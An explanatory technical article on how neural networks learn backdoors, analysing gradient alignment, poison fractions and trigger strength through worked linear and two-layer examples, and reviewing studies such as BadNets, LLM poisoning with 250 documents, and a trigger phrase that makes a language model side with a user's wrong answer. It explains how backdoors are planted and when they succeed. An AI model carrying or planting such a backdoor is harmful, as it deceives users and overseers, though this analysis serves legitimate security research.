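# Why a shared trigger gives a dominant gradient direction early in training, and how neural networks learn backdoors

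## What is a backdoor, and what is meant by a backdoor direction?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it give an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding training samples that pair the trigger with the output they want. The model learns this pairing as it learns everything else, through small adjustments to its weights that reduce its errors.

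The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies backdoors as poisoning attacks, which are attacks on the training stage, and distinguishes them from availability attacks and targeted attacks. An availability attack makes the model worse overall, while a targeted attack changes its answers on a few inputs chosen in advance. A backdoor is more flexible than a targeted attack because the attacker can add the trigger to new inputs after training. It is also harder to notice than an availability attack because a backdoored model can still do well on an ordinary test set, which contains no triggers.

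### A bright pixel and a strange phrase

The standard form of the attack comes from *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. Their simplest case used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They copied randomly chosen training images and added a trigger to the bottom right corner of each copy, either one bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels. That corner is dark in all the original images, so no clean digit could contain the trigger by accident. They gave the copies false labels, for example labelling a 1 with the trigger as a 5, and then retrained the network on the originals and the copies together.

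They did this for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. On clean test digits, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over that of an honestly trained network. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. For some pairs, they had to change the step size or the batch size before training would converge. Their imagined attacker can make these changes because he runs the training, but an attacker who can only contribute data cannot.

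The same method works on text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model that learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model answers Quito when the question starts with that phrase.

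The poisoned digits share a trigger and a label, whereas Khilar's poisoned questions share a trigger and a behaviour but not an output. Agreeing with the user means answering Quito in one sample and some other city in the next. The argument about gradients is simplest when the output is also identical across samples.

A poisoned sample is a training sample with the trigger and the attacker's label or output, and a clean sample is one without the trigger and with its ordinary label. The poison fraction, π, is the share of all training samples that are poisoned. Studies count it in different ways. Gu and colleagues divide the number of added copies by the size of the original training set, so their 10% is about 9% of the final set. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses π for the poisoned share of one of two equally large classes, so the poisoned share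 of the whole training set is π/2. For text, one can also count tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted 250 documents in the training data of a model with 13 billion weights. Each document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and gibberish, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

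Attack success rate and clean accuracy together measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target output. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model gets right. Both are needed because a digit classifier that always answers "5" has a perfect attack success rate for the target 5, but it gets every other digit wrong, so its owner would reject it. The attacker wants a success rate near 100% and unchanged clean accuracy. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00, and clean accuracy stays at about 0.88.

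### Loss, gradients and curvature

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. The digit classifier in *BadNets*, though small by today's standards, has about 281,000 of them. Each setting of these weights is a point in a space of about 281,000 dimensions, called weight space, and training moves this point through the space.

The loss measures how far the model's prediction for a sample is from the sample's label. The per-sample gradient contains, for each weight, the rate at which that loss would change if the weight increased slightly. As a vector in weight space, the gradient points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so training moves the weights the opposite way.

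Training rarely steps on one sample at a time. It draws a batch of B samples, averages their gradients,

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B,

and moves the weights by −ηg, where η is a small number, the learning rate. Poisoned samples go into this average like any others; nothing marks them out. Averaging treats agreement and disagreement very differently, though. Gradients that point the same way survive it at full length, while gradients that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel.

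Gradient alignment measures how closely the directions of two gradients agree. Suppose training takes a small step of size ε on sample 1 alone, moving the weights by −εg₁. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) shows that the loss on sample 1 then changes by about −ε g₁·g₁, which is a decrease unless the gradient is zero. The loss on sample 2 changes by about −ε g₁·g₂. To first order, the loss on sample 2 therefore falls if g₁·g₂ is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and rises if it is negative. Dividing g₁·g₂ by the lengths of both gradients gives the gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

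For a backdoor, high alignment would mean that a step on one triggered image also helps the network learn the other triggered images. But the cosine ignores length. Two gradients can have an alignment of 1 even if one is a thousand times longer than the other, so alignment alone does not determine how fast the network learns. Alignment is also awkward to measure because it requires the full gradient of each sample, while ordinary training needs only the average. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) also reports that the average alignment between pairs of samples fluctuates a lot, especially early in training, which is the period that matters for the claim about backdoors.

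The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how that slope changes as the weights change. It has one entry for each pair of weights, so even for the small digit classifier it would have about 79 billion entries. Computing it is typically infeasible in deep learning, according to course notes from Duke University.

The eigenvectors of the Hessian H are the directions in weight space along which a short step changes the gradient only in that same direction. A step along most directions also changes the gradient in other directions. An eigenvector u satisfies Hu = λu, where the eigenvalue λ is the rate at which the gradient changes along u. A large positive λ means a narrow valley with steep walls, and a λ near zero means flat ground. Below, sharpness means how strongly the loss curves around the current weights, as measured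 by the Hessian's eigenvalues.

These definitions don't imply that gradients point along a high-curvature eigenvector. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as a given direction and separately examines whether the gradients of a group of samples add up along it or cancel out.

### Three things called a direction

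Researchers writing about backdoors use "direction" for at least three different objects, two of which are called a "backdoor direction".

One backdoor direction is the trigger itself, treated as a vector in input space. Seddik and Seddik write a triggered input as x + αv, where x is the clean input, v is a vector of length one that fixes the pattern, and α is its strength. For the bright pixel, v has 784 entries, one per pixel, and all but one are zero; α is the brightness. The attacker chooses v, so it can be known without training a model. Because the corner of the clean digit images is always dark, clean data do not vary along this v, and *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls such a direction unused.

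Another meaning of "backdoor direction" is a direction in a trained model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) run each image through a trained model with and without the trigger, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average the differences across images. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) use a similar method for language models. They subtract the mean activation on ordinary samples from the mean on triggered ones, remove the part along the ordinary mean, and scale the rest to length one. Both groups call the result a backdoor direction. "Activation direction" is a safer name, because subtracting two averages almost always gives a nonzero vector, and a further experiment is needed to find out whether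 that direction controls anything.

The claim about early learning concerns yet another direction, a unit vector u_b in weight space, with one entry per weight, along which the gradients of the poisoned samples are supposed to line up. From here on, "backdoor direction" means only this vector. Since the gradients change whenever the weights do, u_b may well change during training, and if the gradients do not line up, u_b does not exist.

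In the digit classifier, the three vectors have different numbers of entries. The trigger has 784, an activation direction in the last hidden layer has 512, and u_b has about 281,000. They are easy to confuse because in a linear classifier with one weight per pixel, input space and weight space have the same number of dimensions, and people carry over intuitions from that case. The activation work adds to the confusion because both groups then remove their direction from the model's weight matrices. That edit changes the weights, but the direction being removed still has one entry per activation.

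Evidence for one of these directions is therefore not automatically evidence for another. Finding a clean activation direction that switches a trained model's backdoor on and off does not show how the model learned it. The model may have learned the rule in the first hundred steps or the last hundred, from gradients that were aligned throughout or pointed in different directions at first. A fixed pattern in the input does not guarantee aligned gradients either, because the network processes the patch together with a different image each time. Some triggers have no fixed v. Karayalçin and colleagues include several that vary from image to image, and their averaging produces an activation direction for those as well.

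Khilar's results similarly show that weights can reveal a trigger even when the backdoor hardly depends on them. The method compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model and often identifies words of the trigger from the difference. But when Khilar restored all the weights the method had used to their original values, the attack success rate was still 0.97.

### The claim

With these terms the claim has three parts.

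1. The gradients of poisoned samples line up. Each is roughly a positive number times the same unit vector u_b, so the samples differ in how hard they push and barely at all in where.
2. Early in training, these gradients are a small part of the total. One can write the batch gradient as g = βu_b + r, where β is the amount along the backdoor direction and r, the clean residual, is the perpendicular part that comes from clean samples. In this phase, the minority-signal regime, r is much longer than β.
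3. The model nevertheless learns the backdoor early.

*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning, states the shared direction and the mixed batch gradient as formal assumptions, and adds that u_b is an eigenvector of the Hessian.

People who hold this view often call u_b "dominant", which is consistent with the second part if the word refers to the poisoned samples. u_b accounts for most of their gradients, though it may account for very little of the batch gradient. Any vector can be split into two pieces this way, so splitting g assumes little by itself. The substantive claims are about the relative size of the pieces and where they come from. The gradients of clean samples can also have a component along u_b, which may help the backdoor or work against it, and β then combines their contribution with that of the poisoned samples.

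"Early" is the least precise word in the claim. It can mean early in the training run, measured in steps or passes through the data, or it can mean before the model fits the clean samples. If the model fits most clean samples within the first pass and the poisoned ones shortly afterwards, it learns the backdoor early in the first sense but not the second.

Some parts of the claim can also be true without the others. Poisoned gradients might line up almost perfectly and still be too weak for the model to learn the backdoor before it has learned most of the clean task. Or the model might learn the backdoor early for a reason that has little to do with alignment, such as very large gradients on a few samples. Alignment is supposed to explain how the model can learn the backdoor early despite the small share of poisoned samples, and showing that each part is true isn't enough to support that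 explanation.

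## Why do samples that share a trigger push the weights the same way?

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier with one weight per input number. It computes the score w·x for an input x and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) for an input with label y, the per-sample gradient is

−y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)).

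At zero weights the denominator is 2 for every sample, so each sample's gradient is −½ y x, which is half the sample with a sign that depends on the label.

Suppose an attacker takes images with contents c₁, c₂ and so on, adds the trigger αv to each, and labels them all −1. The gradient of poisoned sample i is ½(cᵢ + αv). These gradients share the trigger part but differ in the content part, so how well they line up depends on the relative lengths of the two parts.

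Suppose each poisoned input has content of length 30, perpendicular to v, and a trigger of strength 15. If the contents are uncorrelated, their dot products are about zero, so two poisoned inputs overlap only in their trigger parts, which gives a dot product of 15² = 225. Each input has a squared length of 30² + 15² = 1125. The cosine between two poisoned gradients is therefore 225/1125 = 0.20, an angle of about 78 degrees, which means they agree only weakly.

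The average of 100 such gradients looks very different. (The factor of ½ doesn't affect any angle, so I leave it out below.) The trigger part keeps its full length of 15. The contents, being perpendicular, add up like the sides of a right triangle: the sum of 100 has length 30 × √100 = 300, and their average has length 3. The cosine between the average gradient and v is 15/√(15² + 3²), or about 0.98. For a group of n samples with contents of length C, it is

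α / √(α² + C²/n).

This gives 0.45 for a single sample, 0.71 for four and 0.85 for ten. So the backdoor direction, which in this classifier is v, emerges when the gradients of several poisoned samples are combined, and no single sample's gradient points close to it.

The 100 samples don't have to appear in the same batch. If 1% of the training data is poisoned, a batch of 128 contains one or two poisoned samples on average, and their gradients mostly reflect their content. But the updates add up in the weights, and while the weights are still near zero, 100 poisoned samples spread over 80 batches contribute almost the same sum as 100 in one batch. In a linear classifier, each sample's gradient also keeps the same direction throughout training, and only its length shrinks as the sample's score moves to the correct side.

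The example depends heavily on the strength of the trigger. For handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a whole image has a length of roughly 9 and one bright pixel has a strength of at most 1, so the trigger adds only about 0.01 to the cosine between two poisoned digits. Even if the digits' contents were uncorrelated, it would take about 2,200 of them to bring the average within the same distance of v. Their contents are correlated, because pixel values can't be negative, so the images share an average image that does not cancel.

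### When the poisoned samples come from one class

For each pair of labels, Gu and colleagues took all their poisoned digits from a single class, such as the 1s, so the samples shared the look of a 1 as well as the trigger. Seddik and Seddik also take the poisoned samples in their model from one class. These samples cluster around μ + αv, where μ is the mean of that class.

Suppose the content of length 30 consists of a class mean of length 18, common to all the samples, and an individual remainder of length 24 (18² + 24² = 30²). The cosine between two poisoned gradients then rises from 0.20 to (324 + 225)/1125 = 0.49, because they share the class mean as well as the trigger. But the average of 100 such gradients is less aligned with the trigger than before. Its cosine with the trigger is now only 0.64, while its cosine with the class mean is 0.76.

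Mislabelled 1s with no trigger would have a cosine of 324/900 = 0.36 with each other. Anyone who measures alignment among poisoned samples from one class therefore needs to compare them with mislabelled samples from the same class that have no trigger, because most of the alignment may come from the class.

The two shared parts also fare differently in the full training set. Clean 1s carry the opposite label, so their gradients point the other way along μ, and there are many more of them. If clean images don't vary along v, nothing opposes the trigger part. For two equally large classes with means μ and −μ, where the attacker poisons a fraction π of the first, the average of label times input over all the data is

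(1 − π)μ − (πα/2)v.

The poisoned samples slightly weaken the class signal and add a trigger term. These two effects are separate only if the trigger v is perpendicular to the class signal μ. When they overlap, the two terms mix, and Seddik and Seddik point out that even a classifier trained without poison responds to the trigger.

### Two layers

A network with one hidden layer of N neurons computes

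f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

where wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j, aⱼ is its output weight and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. With the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient for the first-layer weights, averaged over n samples, is

−(1/(n√N)) Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ sᵢᵀ.

Here rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the error on sample i, and sᵢ is a vector whose entry for neuron j is aⱼσ′(wⱼ·xᵢ). Each term is an outer product, a rank-one matrix whose columns are all multiples of the input xᵢ.

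When the errors have the same sign, the cosine between two of these terms is the cosine between the inputs times the cosine between the s vectors. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an entry of s is aⱼ if the neuron is active and zero if not. In a wide layer with random weights, two inputs at an angle of θ degrees have s vectors with a cosine of 1 − θ/180. For the two poisoned inputs from the first example, at 78 degrees, this is 0.56, so the cosine between their first-layer gradients falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Even so, the average of 100 such gradients has a cosine of about 0.96 with the direction they share.

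What does the first step look like as a whole? Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that it is close to a single rank-one matrix, even though it is a sum of many different ones. At a random start the network's output is near zero, so each error rᵢ is about equal to the label yᵢ. The slopes σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) fluctuate around a common average, and in the sum over samples the fluctuations contribute little. Replacing every slope with the average turns every sᵢ into the same multiple of a, the vector of output weights, which leaves a gradient proportional to

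−(Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ) aᵀ.

With high probability, the relative error of this approximation is at most a constant times log²n/√n in the operator norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

The sum in brackets is the same sum of label times input as in the linear classifier, so the contents again cancel and the triggers add up. The first-layer part of u_b therefore becomes the matrix vaᵀ, scaled to length one.

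The trigger and class signal enter the first step as one combined direction. In the two-class example, every neuron moves along the same vector, (1 − π)μ − (πα/2)v, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of aⱼ, so no neuron starts to specialise in the trigger. With a class mean μ of length 18, a trigger of strength α = 15 and a fraction π = 0.02 of the source class poisoned, the class part of this vector has length 17.6 and the trigger part 0.15. The poisoned gradients may therefore agree closely with one another and still be hard to detect in the step the network takes. The next section covers this competition between the class and trigger signals.

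A poisoned dataset doesn't exactly meet the theorem's conditions. Ba and colleagues assume that the inputs come from a single round Gaussian cloud, whereas poisoned data form several clusters. They also assume a smooth σ, output weights held fixed during the step, and a number of samples, input dimensions and neurons that all grow at the same rate. They expect the result to hold under weaker conditions on the inputs, but they did not prove it.

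A rank-one gradient also doesn't always produce a detectable direction in the weights. Below a threshold learning rate, the strongest direction in the updated weight matrix has no overlap with the direction to be learned, because the random initial weights mask it. Even then, for targets that depend on one direction and have a linear part, a step at any positive learning rate lowers the prediction error measured after refitting the output weights on fresh data.

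Seddik and Seddik also cite *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) as a model of learning features in a single step, but its first step is not rank one. Damian and colleagues study targets that depend on r hidden directions, and they subtract the mean and the linear part from the labels before training. This removes the term that dominates in Ba and colleagues' analysis. The remaining signal moves neuron j along Hwⱼ, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. Since H has rank r and every neuron starts with different weights, the neurons move in different directions and together cover all r hidden directions. This signal is smaller than the linear one by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions, and isolating it takes on the order of d² samples.

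If the target has a linear part, that part dominates the first gradient step. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) reports that, in that case, a single large step learns only one direction, no matter how much data there is.

*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) shows that a network can learn further directions at the second step. If the two learning rates grow with the width as N^α₁ and N^α₂, the number of learned directions is α₂/(½ − α₁), rounded down. This is one direction when both exponents are 0.25, and four when both are 0.4. If the second step uses a fresh batch, the network can still learn only directions that have a linear effect on the label. Reusing the first batch removes this limit for suitable learning rates. A trigger that always comes with the same label has a linear effect, so it is present from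 the first step, but it is mixed with the class signal and later steps have to separate the two.

### The strict version of the claim

Ma and colleagues assume much more than this arithmetic shows. The first assumption of their theorem on sharpness-aware training is that the gradient of every triggered state is exactly kᵢu_b, with kᵢ positive, so every pair of poisoned gradients would have a cosine of exactly 1. In the linear example the cosine was 0.20, and raising it to 0.9 would require a trigger of strength 90, three times as long as the content.

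They reason that an attacker stamps a consistent trigger onto varied samples to produce a strong, uniform signal for the target class. They therefore think it reasonable to assume that the gradients are "closely aligned along a single, dominant" direction, and they use the kᵢ to account for small differences in length. But a consistent trigger makes only part of each gradient uniform, and the rest depends on the sample's content. Averaging over a group can cancel the part that depends on content, whereas their theorem concerns the influence of a single triggered state, where there is no averaging.

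The assumption is more plausible for some of their tasks than it would be for images. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the input is only four numbers, and one trigger sets the first to −4.8. If the other three have a combined length of 1, two triggered states have a cosine of about 0.96. In Lunar Lander, however, one trigger sets the left leg's contact sensor to 0, which is also its normal reading in flight. An input of zero contributes nothing to the gradient of the first-layer weights attached to it, so any shared direction among those states has to come from the target action or from other things the states have in common.

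PPO, the learning algorithm in the main experiments, also poses a problem for the requirement that every kᵢ be positive. It scales each sample's gradient by how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, so the gradient reverses for a triggered state where the target action turned out worse than expected.

Ma and colleagues cite "Doan et al., 2021" for the uniform signal, but the paper in their reference list is about a different subject, catastrophic forgetting. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) examines why a network that learns one task after another loses its skill at the earlier ones. The analysis assumes the lazy regime, where the network behaves like a linear model whose input features are the gradients of its output at the start of training. The bound on forgetting depends on the angles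 between the subspaces that two tasks span in this feature space, and it allows more forgetting when the subspaces overlap more.

This supports the general idea that samples with similar gradients affect each other's predictions. But the analysis doesn't cover triggers, and it allows each task to span many directions, so it gives no reason to think that samples within one task have aligned gradients. The first assumption therefore rests on the informal argument about consistent triggers. The gradient comparison that Ma and colleagues plot doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares one triggered state with benign ones, not with other triggered states.

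### Coherent gradients

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes an explanation for why networks that could memorise random labels still find general patterns in real data. The hypothesis is that similar examples have similar gradients, so the summed gradient is strongest in the directions that many examples share, and the weights change fastest in those directions. Training would therefore favour changes that help many examples at once.

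He illustrates this with two examples, each of which the network could fit equally well in a way that works for both or in a way specific to that example. The shared part appears twice in the sum of their gradients, and each specific part appears once. This gap grows with the number of examples, since the squared length of the sum of m equally long gradients is m times that of one gradient if they are all perpendicular, and m² times if they are identical. The 100 poisoned samples above combine both cases. Their contents contribute 100 × 900 = 90,000 to the squared length of the sum, and their triggers contribute 100² × 225 = 2,250,000.

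So the hypothesis only requires the individual gradients to share a part, and they can otherwise differ widely. The 2022 paper *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* introduced a measure of coherence, which is the average dot product between per-sample gradients with a suitable scaling. It is 1 when all gradients are identical and 0 when their average is zero. When the dot product is divided by the average squared gradient length, the poisoned group scores 0.20, even though its average gradient points almost exactly along v. A low score is therefore not evidence against the group having a backdoor direction, but it does rule out the strict version of the hypothesis.

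Chatterjee tested the idea by giving random labels to part of the MNIST digits and training a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 ReLU neurons. He predicted that the network would learn the mislabelled digits more slowly than the correctly labelled ones, because mislabelled digits have less in common with each other, and it did. He did not test poisoned digits, which are also mislabelled but share a trigger and usually a label. The hypothesis implies that they should behave more like a small class of their own than like random label noise.

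His direct evidence from gradients is weaker than his evidence from the learning curves. He recorded 400 per-sample gradients for only 600 of the network's weights, and described the difference between the two groups over the first ten steps as somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so. He also believes that the mechanism works for small batches, but does not show it.

The hypothesis was meant to explain generalisation, which for a backdoor means working on new images that carry the trigger. Removing one of the 100 poisoned samples removes 1% of the summed gradient from the trigger but all of the gradient from that sample's own content, so what the network learns from the group depends little on any one image. It is less clear how far gradient alignment explains generalisation in ordinary training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes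 a later study of gradient coherence that found further evidence for the link but called it "complicated".

### Where the alignment should weaken

The derivation holds only if the trigger looks the same in every sample. If each sample has its own pattern vᵢ, the shared term α² in the dot product becomes α² vᵢ·vⱼ, which is zero for patterns that don't overlap. Moving one patch around the image has the same effect in a linear classifier, because each position has its own weights. Chatterjee similarly notes that, for networks at the start of training, two images that differ in the brightness of some pixels count as similar, while an image and its shifted copy do not. A convolutional layer is an exception. It applies the same small filter at every position, so a patch that moves can still push that filter's weights in the same direction.

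The target output matters as much as the trigger. In a classifier with K classes and zero weights, every class starts with probability 1/K, and the gradient of a sample is the outer product of its input with a vector of K output errors. Two samples with the same label have the same error vector, while two with different labels have error vectors with a cosine of −1/(K − 1). With ten classes, if two poisoned samples have an input cosine of 0.20 but different target labels, their gradient cosine is 0.20 × (−0.11), or about −0.02, despite their identical triggers. If the attacker spreads the target labels evenly over all the classes, the trigger's contributions to the summed gradient cancel completely.

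The poisoned samples for Khilar's language model share a behaviour but not an answer, so they push the output-layer weights towards different words. Their gradients could still align in layers where the network represents something like agreement with the user, but only if the network already has such a feature.

Suppose the trigger reverses the label in a two-class task, so that triggered samples of each class get the other class's label. The trigger then occurs equally often with both labels and has no linear effect. The product of the trigger and the class signal predicts the label instead. In the setting of Damian and colleagues, a second-order relation like this takes about d² samples to isolate.

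The input to a deeper layer is no longer content plus trigger, because the layers below have mixed the two. In the ReLU network above, the gradient for the output weights is proportional to the hidden activations. At a random start, two poisoned inputs with a cosine of 0.20 have activations with a cosine of 0.42. Two clean inputs with a cosine of 0 have activations with a cosine of 0.32, because ReLU activations are never negative. The gap between poisoned and clean pairs therefore shrinks from 0.20 in the inputs to 0.11 in the activations.

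Once some neurons respond to the trigger, triggered inputs produce similar activations in the layers above, and their gradients there line up more closely. Strong alignment in a deep layer late in training may therefore result from the network having learned the backdoor. Determining whether alignment also caused that learning requires measurements from before the network learned the backdoor.

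## How can a rare trigger be learned while clean samples dominate the gradient?

The gradients of 100 poisoned samples can average to a vector that points almost exactly along the trigger. But if 1% of the training data is poisoned, those 100 samples come with 9,900 clean ones, and training follows the average gradient over all 10,000. The poisoned samples can therefore contribute only a small part of the step even when their gradients align. A model can still respond strongly to a trigger whose direction makes up very little of its weight vector, and under some conditions it does so after a single step.

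### The minority-signal regime

Ma and colleagues split the batch gradient into a backdoor part and a clean residual, g = β_b u_b + r, and assume that β_b is positive and r is not zero. They take a non-zero r to define the early stage of training, when the gradient does not yet point entirely in the backdoor direction.

While the model still makes errors on clean samples, r collects their gradients. If r were zero, the whole batch gradient would lie along u_b, and only the backdoor would be left to learn. A non-zero r therefore rules out the late stage of training in which the model has already finished the clean task.

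The condition that r is non-zero doesn't rule out much else, though. It holds before the model learns the backdoor and usually afterwards too, when the poisoned gradients have shrunk and r again makes up nearly all of the batch gradient. To place a model in the minority-signal regime, one also has to check that r is much longer than β_b u_b and that the loss on triggered samples is still high. Ma and colleagues need the condition for a narrower purpose, since the boost their theorem derives for sharpness-aware training disappears when r is zero.

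### One gradient step

A linear classifier with logistic loss shows how this can work. There are two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1, and a clean input with label y is yμ plus noise. The attacker takes inputs from the negative class, adds the trigger αv and labels them +1, so a poisoned input is −μ + αv plus noise. The trigger's direction v is perpendicular to μ, and π is the poisoned share of all samples.

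At zero weights, each sample pulls the weights along its input times its label. For a clean sample of either class this is μ, and for a poisoned one it is −μ + αv. If the noise averages out, the weights move along

(1 − π)μ + π(−μ + αv) = (1 − 2π)μ + παv.

The margin of an input is its score times the label it is supposed to get, which for a triggered input is the attacker's label. A positive margin means that the classifier gives that label. Up to the same constant factor, the margins after one step are

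- clean inputs: (1 − 2π)‖μ‖²
- triggered inputs: πα² − (1 − 2π)‖μ‖².

With π = 0.01, ‖μ‖ = 1 and α = 15, the class part of the step has length 0.98 and the trigger part 0.15, so the trigger accounts for about 2% of the step's squared length. Yet the classifier is already more confident on triggered inputs, with a margin of 1.27, than on clean ones, with a margin of 0.98.

This happens because the trigger's strength affects both the weight it gets in training and the size of its input at test time. Its effect on the output therefore grows with the square of its strength, but only linearly with how often it appears in training. The step gives the trigger a weight of 0.15, and a triggered test input multiplies that weight by 15, which gives 2.25. The class signal gets a weight of 0.98, but the test input contains only one unit of it, so it contributes 0.98.

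These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular dataset. The trigger is fifteen times as long as the class mean, but the class mean is usually a small part of an input. If the inputs have 900 pixels with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the noise has a length of about 30, so the trigger is about half as long as the noise. With enough training samples for the noise to average out of the weights, this classifier would get about 84% of clean inputs right after one step, and the attack success rate would be about 90%.

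With a trigger of strength 8 the attack fails at this step. The trigger then adds only 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 to the score, which isn't enough to overcome the 0.98 against it, and the margin is −0.34. The threshold is

α = ‖μ‖ √((1 − 2π)/π),

or about 9.9 at a poison fraction of 1% and about 32 at 0.1%. The required strength thus grows roughly as 1/√π, which is also the exponent that Seddik and Seddik derive for a classifier that cannot change its features (for one that can, they find a gentler fourth root).

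So if this account is right, the model should learn fainter or rarer triggers later, which can be tested. Gradient alignment is the same at poison fractions of 1% and 0.001%, but at 0.001% it cannot make the model learn the backdoor in the first step unless the trigger is enormous.

### After the first step

A rare trigger can still be learned after clean samples outweigh it in the first gradient step. With logistic loss, each sample's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is the sample's current margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start, about 0.02 at a margin of 4, and about 0.98 at a margin of −4. As the model learns to classify samples correctly, they contribute less to the gradient, so the samples it still gets badly wrong make up a larger share.

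This eventually lets the model learn the trigger of strength 8. Without noise, and with full-data steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the triggered margin falls for roughly the first 16 steps, because the weights grow along μ and the poisoned inputs contain −μ. Meanwhile, the clean samples contribute less to the gradient as their margins rise. The triggered margin then starts to rise and becomes positive between steps 35 and 40. By then the clean margin is about 1.2 and the clean loss has fallen by about 60%. The model learns this backdoor after most of the clean task, using gradients that point in the same direction as before.

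The balance between clean and poisoned samples can shift considerably. Suppose 99 clean samples have reached a margin of 4 and one poisoned sample has a margin of −4. The clean samples' factors add up to 1.8, while the poisoned sample's factor is 0.98. In real data some clean samples stay hard to classify, so r shrinks but does not approach zero.

When the model learns the trigger first, as at strength 15, the poisoned gradients fade before the clean ones because the triggered margin rises faster from the first step. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from the clean task. If the trigger is very strong, the poisoned gradients can even fade too soon. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), an analysis of regularised linear classifiers, reports that attack success peaks at a finite trigger strength, because large triggers push the loss on poisoned samples into its flat tail.

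In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured this fading in a classifier with two hidden layers. They first trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They then copied 1% of the images, put a white square in the top left corner of each copy, labelled the copies "coat", and continued training for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. The squares ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14 pixels. In each epoch, the researchers averaged the gradients of the clean and the poisoned samples separately and compared the two averages.

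In the early epochs, the poisoned gradients were clearly longer than the clean ones. By the end, both the ratio of their lengths and the cosine between their averages had moved towards zero. One would expect this if the network at first had only the backdoor left to learn and then learned it.

Ma and colleagues cite this study to support their assumption about the early phase of training. But the network had already learned the clean task when the poisoned samples were added, so most clean gradients were small from the start. The experiment shows that poisoned gradients shrink once the network has learned the trigger, but not what happens when the network must learn a rare trigger and the clean task at the same time. Averaging over a whole epoch would also hide the first few steps.

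### Batches without a poisoned sample

The worked example uses the average over the whole dataset, whereas training sees one batch at a time. Ma and colleagues cap the poison fraction at 0.4% and choose the batch size separately for each task. With a batch size of, say, 64, the chance that a random batch contains at least one poisoned sample is

1 − 0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.23.

In the other 77% of batches, no poisoned sample contributes to β_b. The decomposition with a positive β_b therefore describes the average gradient, or the gradient in the minority of batches that contain poison. Those batches usually contain only one poisoned sample, which makes up 1/64 of the batch, or 1.6%, about four times the share of poisoned samples in the dataset. The backdoor signal is thus present only in occasional batches, with runs of clean batches between them.

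For a linear classifier with weights near zero, occasional large updates from poisoned samples add up to the same total as small updates at every step. If the trigger is a pixel that is dark in every clean image, clean samples have no gradient on that pixel's weight, so the steps in between cannot undo those updates. Weights inside a deep network usually lack this protection, so clean steps can weaken the backdoor or happen to strengthen it before the next poisoned sample appears.

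Souly and colleagues varied the size and frequency of the bursts of poisoned samples. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and poisoned batches came every step, every second step or every fifth step.

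The total number of poisoned samples predicted the attack success rate well in all these arrangements. But when each batch contained a higher share of poisoned samples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, but leave the idea for future work. They expect the effect to matter little in realistic attacks, where a batch would rarely contain many poisoned samples.

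If gradients simply added up, 50 poisoned samples would have the same effect in one batch as spread over ten. Packing them into one batch could be less effective for two reasons. The gradients in a batch are all computed at the same weights, so none can correct for errors in the others. Many optimisers also limit the size of each step, however much of the batch is poisoned.

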